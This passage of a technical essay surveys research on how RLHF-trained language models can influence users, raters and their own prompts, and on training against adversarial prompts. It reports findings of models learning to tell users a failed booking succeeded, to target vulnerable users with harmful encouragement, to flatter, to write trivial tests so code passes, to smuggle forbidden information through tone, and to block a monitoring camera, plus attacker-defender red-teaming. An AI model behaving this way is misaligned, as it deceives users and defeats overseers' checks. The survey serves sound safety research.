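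2. The reward for a reply therefore includes nothing for the prompts that the reply would bring.
3. The gradient makes a reply more likely only if its reward is high.
4. So a reply that steers users towards easy questions gets no more credit than an equally good reply that doesn't.

If this is right, treating prompts as fixed is a safeguard as well as a simplification, because the gradient term that standard RLHF omits would reinforce replies that lead to high-scoring prompts.

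The argument is right about the gradient when a company trains on single replies to stored prompts. But the company also chooses which trained model to release, and the reward may depend on how a reply affects the person who rates it.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study auto-induced distribution shift, which is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be good. A collision alarm that works well helps drivers avoid crashes, which changes the situations it later has to judge. The researchers worry about systems that score better by changing their inputs when the designers wanted them to handle the same inputs better. They distinguish four terms:

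- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In the earlier example, the model could raise its average score by about 0.005 by discouraging hard questions, so it had an incentive to do so. Training on a stored list of prompts hides this incentive, but it would appear if the company compared several versions of the model on the prompts each one attracts and kept the version with the highest average score. Even then, the discouraging version might not win, because the company would need about 37,000 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

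Hiding an incentive from a system doesn't stop it from producing the rewarded behaviour by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to giving a system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. A chatbot with that incentive might withhold a good argument because it could change someone's mind.

### A game against the previous round

The researchers tested which algorithms keep an incentive hidden by adapting the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a learner plays against its own last move, which affects its reward but which it can't observe.

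| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, whatever the learner did in the previous one. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. For a chatbot, cooperating would be like giving a slightly worse reply today because it leads to an easier question tomorrow. A learner passes the test if it defects, ignoring the later benefit.

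Krueger and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with no weight on future rewards. It almost always passed, because each update depends only on the current round's reward, which defecting always raises.

They then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. This selection forms an outer loop around the learners' gradient training. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the test, even though the program scored each one on its reward in a single round.

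They failed because the outer loop compares whole learners instead of single moves. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it earns about 0, while one that usually defects earns about −0.5. Suppose five learners all cooperate, with no gradient training between rounds, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the program copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy also earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector now earns −0.5. A round later both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators earn 0. The program starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and after a few more rounds all five cooperate again.

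The researchers also tried an outer loop that summed each learner's rewards over the interval. It failed only when the interval was longer than one round, as we would expect if it credited learners for the later effects of their moves.

Q-learning can fail without any outer loop. It estimates the average reward for each move and usually chooses the move with the higher estimate. With no weight on the future and a random move 10% of the time, it failed in ten of 30 runs. These included three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues highlight, in which it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. All 30 runs started from a special setup that included one made-up record of defecting and earning −0.5. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

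In the failed runs, the learner usually cooperated after cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating stayed near zero. An occasional defection earned 0.5 and raised the estimate for defecting. But once the learner switched to defecting, it began to earn −0.5, the estimate for defecting fell, and it went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed at about −0.07, and the pattern persisted when the test ran for 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000.

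RLHF has some protection against this mistake because it compares replies to the same prompt. In each row of the table, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. Q-learning went wrong by averaging over both rows. Human raters compare replies within one row, and GRPO also computes its baseline within one row.

Users usually give thumbs-up ratings without seeing a second reply to compare. Suppose model A's replies drive away its most demanding users over a month, while model B's demanding users stay. A's remaining users then give thumbs-ups more often than B's users do. If the company trains a reward model on both sets of ratings, the reward model may learn to score A's style of reply higher, even though the ratings differed because of who was giving them.

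### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender predicts which article a visitor will click and puts one type of article at the top. The top article makes visitors of that user type more interested in similar articles, and more or less likely to return depending on how much it interests them. The recommender's training rewards only accurate predictions.

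The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. Each trial had 20 recommenders, and the outer loop of population-based training copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that.

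The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, and the site usually ended up with a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The results therefore show that selecting accurate recommenders can make such changes faster or larger, but not how often they happen on real sites. Ordinary training also changed users, though it had no outer loop to reward recommenders for changing them.

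### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice that improves one copy, a competitor gets the benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training and prevented every Q-learning failure. The main exception was that learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop compared only ten of them after every round. Context swapping also worked in a prediction test, where a learner could accept a larger error on one number now to make another easier to predict in the next round.

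Context swapping didn't work for the recommenders. It had no significant effect on how much users changed under population-based training, and it made ordinary recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the site end up with different users, so what a recommender learns in one copy may be wrong in the next.

A chatbot company could try something similar when it compares candidate models on live users in an A/B test, by moving each user to a different candidate every day. If one candidate drove away demanding users, all the candidates would benefit from their absence. But the company would also find it harder to tell which candidate people wanted to come back to, and the purpose of the test may be to find that out.

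### Choosing which model to release

Standard RLHF doesn't use population-based training, but companies do something similar when they test several versions of a model on users and build the next release from the winner. If they choose the winner by how many people return, a version can win by serving its users better or by changing them, even if the people running the test don't intend the change or know about it.

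One round of this selection is much weaker than gradient training, which can adjust billions of parameters thousands of times between two releases. Suppose a company compares ten candidates that differ by chance in how strongly they steer users, and the correlation between steering and the test result is 0.2. The best of ten normally distributed results is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the winner will on average steer users 0.3 standard deviations more than a typical candidate. If each release starts from the last winner and the new candidates vary just as much, steering will increase by about 1.5 standard deviations after five releases.

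Population-based training failed the prisoner's dilemma test only with large populations and short intervals between comparisons. A company that compares a few models every few months meets neither condition. But an A/B test of retention measures later effects directly, like the outer loop that added up rewards over several rounds.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection as one of four ways a model could come to influence outcomes even though no gradient runs through that influence. Economic competition can also select for such influence. A company whose model makes people dependent on it may outlast its rivals, even if the company never measures dependence.

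Hudson studies models that predict the results of possible decisions. A model rewarded for accuracy may misreport its predictions to steer people towards the decision with the most predictable result. Hudson proposes scoring each model by how much it beats the others at predicting the result of the same decision. A more predictable result then helps every model equally, so no model gains an advantage by steering people towards it. Comparing replies to the same prompt has a similar effect in RLHF, but comparing models' average ratings from different users doesn't.

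### Influencing the person who gives the rating

Even if the prompt is fixed, a reply can affect the person who judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to include this effect. In this model, a person's state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions, determines how they reward each action, and an AI system's actions can change that state of mind.

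In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, influencing him is worthwhile from the third step. If it maximises the rating he gives afterwards, one step is enough, because Bob has already changed when he gives it.

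A system can have an incentive to influence people even if it gets no credit for later prompts. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF partly resembles this case, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to affect them. Without special measures, training may favour replies that win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The researchers also list RLHF among methods that optimise only one step ahead, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive.

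Short horizons can even encourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the site less. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn forms of influence that take several steps, and gives it more time to earn reward from them.

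Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and find problems with all of them. For example, an objective based on a person's original preferences can lock those preferences in. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient initially wanted might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Under a more cautious objective, a system is acceptable only if the person would be at least as satisfied with it as with no AI, whichever of his possible sets of preferences we judge by. In some cases, only a system that does nothing meets this condition.

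### Training on users' ratings

In standard RLHF, paid annotators usually rate the replies, and the model knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a particular reply. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators generally share, but it can't easily target individuals. When companies train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person who rates the reply also wrote the user messages in the prompt.

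In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected conversations between simulated users and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each interaction. In two of their four settings, the model gave a single reply and got no credit for anything that happened later. It still learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and to agree strongly with extreme political views, because those users rated such replies higher.

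The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from details about them in the prompt and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while responding appropriately to the rest. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

The other two settings had two turns. In one, the user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel in such bad weather. The suggestion influences the user's next message, and training favoured it because users rated the model badly when it admitted the error.

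To prevent this, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data.

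In the final setting, a simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, makes a choice, and then rates the model's later messages. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise those ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Training thus rewarded a reply for its effect on what the user did and how they rated the rest of the conversation.

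Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setting is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but didn't find significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

The study's users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit any such users, even if they are rare. The study didn't measure how many real users would behave this way.

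### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

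OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The results were positive, and the model also did well on most of the company's own evaluations. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it.

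So user feedback influenced both the training reward and the decision to release the model, and both times it seems to have favoured sycophancy. But this isn't evidence that training rewarded the model for changing its prompts, because an agreeable reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately, with no effect on later questions. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't report whether users' questions changed, and doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes.

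OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain that trend. Earlier models may have contributed, but so might word of mouth, new features or a change in who was using ChatGPT.

In response, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage flattery if people eventually tire of it, just as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. But it could also reward a model for changing users over several months so that they become easier to satisfy. That depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction and whether it uses the results in the training reward, release decisions or both.

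### Limiting credit for later effects

Multi-turn training is designed to reward a model for asking about a user's holiday budget when the question leads to a better plan, but it can also reward the model for persuading someone to abandon a difficult request.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that lets a model learn to plan ahead without this kind of credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for taking action a in state s is

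r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training maximises this reward one step at a time. The overseer must judge the action before seeing its consequences, so the budget question earns approval if the overseer can see why it would help, whatever the user says next.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, this training gives a system no incentive to control later states or rewards. The system can still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

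The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the next step easy. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. MONA earned lower rewards during training and produced better code. They had instructed the model to program badly at the start so that training had room to improve it.

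In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewrite. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

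The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box in the hole. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval signal less accurate, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well, but at some horizons they still did well without blocking the camera.

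MONA depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval signal. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by having a fixed model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model being trained learned to use the tone of its summaries to influence the fixed model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

This matters for methods such as CollabLLM, whose look-ahead scores also reward a model for influencing the simulated user. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval based on simulated results to lose most of MONA's benefits, though it can still prevent a model from learning tricks that work only on real people.

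The main drawback of MONA is that a model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. The researchers give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which experts initially took for a mistake. This drawback could also be large in conversation. In the teaching experiment by Shani and colleagues, the single-reply judge had a similar role to MONA's overseer, and training on whole conversations gave clearly better results with the larger models. But that experiment didn't test MONA or check for harmful influence.

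Single-reply RLHF already has MONA's one-step horizon. If annotators consider how a reply will help the user later, their judgements also supply some of the foresight that MONA uses. MONA can't fix the problems that remain within a single reply, including sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually better. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may not be able to evaluate.

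### Influence as a by-product

If a company trains only on stored prompts, uses paid annotators, scores one reply at a time and doesn't choose models by retention, training gives no direct credit for changing users' prompts, which is an advantage. Changing the model's parameters in one particular direction would steer users most effectively. If training changes a million parameters in a random direction, typically only about a thousandth of the change will be in that direction. Training on the missing gradient term would directly push the parameters that way.

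But training doesn't change parameters at random. Annotators may prefer warm, confident replies, and the same qualities may lead users to bring the model more personal problems or stop checking its answers elsewhere. Training the model to be better liked would then also make it more influential. The strength of this effect depends on how much the changes that please annotators also influence users, which none of these experiments measures.

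A model could also apply what it learned in training to new situations. Hudson points out that a model trained entirely on historical data may later recognise that it can influence outcomes, and act on this. This seems more likely if training has taught the model to pursue high scores in general than if it has only made certain kinds of reply more common. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that MONA removes training's incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it for other reasons.

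Accidental influence can still be harmful. In the example of retraining on tax questions, the model drove away most of the experts, although training never rewarded it for doing so.

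## When prompts are chosen to make the model fail

Most people who reword a question want a better answer, but some want the model to do what its developers tried to prevent. The model's average reward poorly predicts how easily they will succeed.

Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, and each failure costs 10 points of reward. The failures lower the average by only 0.0001. A training set the size of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would have a 27% chance of containing even one of them. But someone who tries 100,000 independent prompts from the same distribution finds a failure with probability

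1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

and can then send that prompt as often as he likes. Random testing isn't much help to the developers. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 random prompts without a failure, and an attacker's prompts aren't random.

We could instead judge a policy by its score on its worst prompt, minₓ Jₓ(π). Prompt offsets make this unreliable, though. If a reward model subtracts 100 from every reply to a recipe request, recipes become the worst prompts for every policy, even though the reward model fits people's comparisons as well as before. A better measure is the policy's largest shortfall from the best possible policy:

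maxₓ [ Jₓ(π*) − Jₓ(π) ]

An offset changes both terms equally, so it cancels. This measure also doesn't blame a policy for prompts that have no good answer.

### What an adversary can exploit

The policy π* has the highest possible Jₓ on every prompt, so its lowest score can't be below any other policy's lowest score. The same is true of its average on any mix of prompts, even if an attacker studies the policy before choosing the mix. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, prove a version of this for groups of users. If each prompt states which group the user belongs to, the ordinary RLHF solution is also the best policy for the worst-off group. (It may not be the only one, since a policy can do slightly worse for a well-served group without changing the minimum.)

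Choosing the prompts therefore helps an attacker only where the real policy falls short of π*. If the training prompts leave out some kind of request, nothing in the objective improves the replies to it. If the policy shares parameters between prompts, training can make replies to some prompts worse in order to improve replies to others, and an attacker can send the prompts that get the worse replies. In the tax example, the policy trained mostly on beginners' prompts would get an average reward of only 0.31 if every prompt came from an expert.

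The reward model can also be wrong, so a policy that is optimal for the learned reward can still give bad replies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports on RLHF with adversarially trained reward models. A judge model preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model, but stronger adversarial training brought no significant further gain. The comparison used general chat prompts, so it shows better replies to ordinary requests but does not measure resistance to attack.

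Even π* can fail occasionally, because the KL penalty keeps some probability on every reply the starting model might give. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and that reply scores 3 points lower than the alternative. With β = 1, π* still gives the harmful reply about 0.05% of the time. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once.

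### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed list of trick questions passes the replay test, but an adaptive attacker's messages depend on the model's replies. If developers replay an adaptive attacker's saved messages to a new model, it may resist all of them, but the attacker would have written different messages to that model. A good score on saved attacks can therefore overstate how well the model will resist live ones.

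*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the distinction formally by what the loss in each round can depend on. An oblivious adversary's losses can depend only on the learner's current action, while an adaptive adversary's losses can also depend on earlier actions.

### A guarantee for arbitrary prompts

The theorems about RLHF described earlier assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, which an attacker has no reason to respect. Some bandit theory does without this assumption. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, study an algorithm called SquareCB that works for any sequence of contexts, including one chosen by an adversary who reacts to the learner. With prompts as contexts and replies as actions, each round works like this:

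1. A prompt arrives, and the learner predicts the loss of each of K possible replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It gives every reply except the apparent best a probability of 1/(K + γ·gap), where the gap is how much worse that reply's predicted loss is. The apparent best reply gets the remaining probability.
3. It draws a reply, observes the loss and updates its predictions.

The constant γ controls exploration, and a larger γ makes the learner stick more closely to the apparent best reply. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best policy on the same prompts. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ,

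regret ≤ 4√(K·T·S) + 8√(K·T·log(2/δ))

where S is a limit on the total squared error of the learner's predictions.

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt distribution. On each prompt, the learner's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a small amount due to exploration plus an amount that depends on its prediction errors for that prompt. Some prediction methods keep their total error within a limit, S, for every sequence of prompts. If the learner is choosing among 1,000 possible loss functions, S can be as low as 14. With ten replies and δ = 0.05, the average regret per prompt is then at most about 0.10 after a million prompts and 0.01 after 100 million.

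Foster and Rakhlin assume that the true average loss is one of the functions the learner considers, but they show that the guarantee weakens gradually if this is only approximately true. The adversary chooses the prompts but can't adjust the losses in response to the learner, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who also submits dishonest ratings. The bound is also proportional to √K, where K is the number of possible replies, so it is useless with 10⁴⁷ replies. A variant for actions that are points in a d-dimensional ball replaces K with d.

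The learner must also keep learning. SquareCB can fail on a new kind of prompt, but it observes the loss and adjusts, which limits the total damage an attacker can do. A language model whose parameters stay the same after release is just as likely to fail the next time someone sends the same prompt. Limiting total loss is also not enough when a single failure would be a disaster.

### Regret that ignores the policy's influence

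SquareCB's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses prompts in response to the learner's earlier replies. But regret compares the learner with the best policy only on the prompts that occurred, and a different policy might have received easier ones.

Suppose a chatbot can either insult its first visitor or be polite. If it insults him, he organises a crowd that sends it only unanswerable prompts from then on. If it is polite, everyone sends easy prompts. After the insult, every possible reply has a loss of 1, so no reply would have done better on the prompts that arrived. The chatbot's regret is therefore zero, even though it would have had no loss if it had been polite.

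This is a chat version of an example from Arora and colleagues, who propose measuring policy regret instead. Let ℓₜ be the loss in round t, let y₁, y₂, … be the learner's actions, and let z be a single action it could have taken in every round.

ordinary regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, yₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z)

policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(z, …, z)

In both ordinary regret and policy regret, z is the action that makes the regret largest. Ordinary regret replaces only the current action with z and keeps the history as it was. Policy regret also replaces the past actions, so it includes the adversary's different reaction. If the chatbot insults its first visitor with probability p, its expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT. The two measures are the same against an oblivious adversary.

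A learner can reduce its ordinary regret by increasing its own losses. Suppose one action always leads to a next round in which every action has the maximum loss. A learner that keeps choosing that action has almost no regret, because from the second round on, every alternative has the same loss. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive.

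Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary, because one early action can affect every later round. But if the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the learner can repeat each action for a block of τ rounds and learn from the average loss, since only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the previous block's action. For the standard problem with a fixed set of actions, this gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Ignoring constants, policy regret after a million rounds would be 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret.

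A company could do something similar by testing each candidate model for longer than users remember the last one. But users who leave for good effectively have unlimited memory. Aiming for low policy regret also conflicts with hiding the incentive to change users. Context swapping hides it by moving users between models quickly, so that no model gets credit for changing them, but long test blocks give a model credit for its later effects. A learner with low policy regret would learn not to insult the visitor, but it might also learn to drive away people with hard questions.

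### Giving more weight to difficult prompts

The simplest way to prepare for a bad mix of prompts is to reweight the prompts developers already have. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović train for the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. They use total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In each batch, the algorithm finds the permitted weights that give the highest loss and takes a gradient step using them. In a batch of ten comparisons, each starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the algorithm can move all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, raising its weight to 0.3. With ρ = 1, the comparison with the highest loss gets all the weight.

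The table shows how accurately the resulting reward models, which have 2 billion parameters, picked the better reply on the RewardBench benchmark.

| ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
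| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best average is only 0.6 points above standard training, which is within the uncertainty of five runs. Accuracy collapses at higher values of ρ. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the very large range of distributions that the reward model must handle. Comparisons that annotators labeled wrongly may also contribute, because they tend to have a high loss and the algorithm gives them more weight.

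Robust training of the policies also brought modest gains. With PPO and ρ = 0.1, scores on the two outside test sets rose from 66.9 to 68.1 and from 59.9 to 61.6. With DPO and ρ = 0.4, one score fell from 69.2 to 68.5 and the other rose from 61.1 to 64.4.

The PPO version also gives more weight to prompts whose replies score low after the KL penalty, which is a further weakness. A low score may come from an offset shared by every reply to the prompt, in which case the algorithm concentrates on prompts where the policy has nothing to improve. DPO avoids this problem because its loss depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt.

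In theory, robust reward modelling needs about 1/ε² steps with 1/ε² comparisons each to come within ε of the best robust loss, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. Reweighting can't help with prompts that aren't in the data. If one prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, almost no batch will contain such a prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues weight groups of users instead of individual prompts. They treat training as a game in which the policy is trained to lower the weighted loss and an adversary controls the weights. In each round, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the policy. Groups with high cumulative losses therefore count for more. In tests on survey data about global opinions, the method significantly improved results for the worst-served groups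 and reduced the differences between groups.

The method requires a group label for each comparison, and Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may lower average performance. A high loss doesn't always mean that the policy serves a group badly. If a group's members are evenly split on every pair of replies, no policy can get their DPO loss below 0.69. Suppose a second group of the same size has clear preferences and a loss of 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the divided group will have more than 99% of the weight after about 100 rounds, even though the policy can't do any better for it.

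*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups mathematics prompts by how often the current policy solves them, which removes the need for labelled users. A bandit algorithm acts as the adversary and sets each group's weight, capped at 15. The groups change as the policy improves, so the effective prompt distribution is endogenous to training.

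### Writing prompts that the policy can learn from

A model that writes new prompts can go beyond the stored list. The eva method of Ye and colleagues, described earlier, is a game between a creator that writes prompts and a solver that answers them. The creator looks for prompts that maximize the solver's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, rather than prompts that minimize its reward. This keeps the creator from favoring impossible prompts, on which even the best policy does badly.

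Nobody knows the best policy's reward, so eva estimates regret from the gap in scores among the solver's own replies. Ye and colleagues tested different ways for eva to choose which prompts to rewrite. The table shows the win rate on Arena-Hard after DPO.

| Prompts used after the first round of DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6% |
| Existing prompts with large gaps, no rewriting | 55.3% |
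| Rewritten prompts, chosen at random | 57.5% |
| Rewritten prompts with small gaps | 52.3% |
| Rewritten prompts with large gaps (eva) | 60.1% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |

Both the selection and the rewriting helped, and eva did about as well as training on new human prompts. But eva estimates regret from the gap in reward between sampled replies, so if every reply is equally harmful, the estimate is zero and eva is unlikely to select the prompt. This makes eva better at improving skills the solver has partly learned than at finding prompts on which it always fails.

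Eva's prompts also moved towards mathematics and coding over successive rounds, which may not match what users ask. Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as fixed and correct, but acknowledge that it may need retraining too, because new prompts can differ from those it was trained on.

### Training against an opponent

Researchers can find prompts that cause harmful replies by rewarding the prompt generator when the policy fails. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a stored request, the defender answers it, and a separate judge model classifies the exchange. Half of the requests are harmless. The defender loses points for harmful replies and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

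Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender's reply to every prompt has a reward of at least zero. They assume that a refusal always has a reward of exactly zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. No prompt can give it a lower reward than that average, because the attacker would then switch to that prompt.

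At a zero-sum equilibrium, a defender that maximizes reward while treating the attacker's current prompts as fixed also gets the best possible worst-case reward. So a performatively stable defender is performatively optimal, unlike the model that discouraged hard questions. This holds because the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, which isn't true of ordinary users.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one is difficult in practice. The theorem also defines a reply as safe if the judge scores it at least zero. The training game sums separate rewards for harmlessness and for refusing correctly. If these rewards are equally large, a harmful reply to a harmless request scores zero in total, so a score of zero wouldn't guarantee safety.

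The experiments still found large improvements. The table shows results for two models that had already been through safety training, on fixed test prompts.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies on the hardest test | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 99.2% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
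| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 36.9% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

The Llama model became safer but refused more harmless requests and gave worse chat replies. Imitation training on Qwen's own earlier replies preserved its chat quality. Without this training, harmful replies fell further, to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped to 21.0%.

Liu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. It quickly became nearly perfect on those attacks, but with the same imitation training it still gave harmful replies 50.5% of the time on the hardest test. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its prompts. When both sides trained together, no tactic appeared in more than 30% of prompts. Without imitation training, self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone.

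Adaptive attacks remained a serious problem. On two tests that adapt a single message to the model's replies, the Qwen model's failure rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. On a test that adapts over several turns, it fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play had trained the defender on single exchanges, which may partly explain the multi-turn result.

The judge could also have rewarded the wrong replies. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with a different judge and got slightly better results on most safety measures, and the adaptive tests used still other judges. The improvement therefore probably didn't come only from exploiting one judge's errors, though different judges can make the same errors.

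Several projects vary this design. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and freezes the attacker while it trains the defender. During that phase, the attacker's prompts are exogenous and training pushes the defender towards the best reply to each one. The prompts become endogenous when the attacker trains against the new defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps one model in both roles and has an external judge score each reply from 1 to 5.

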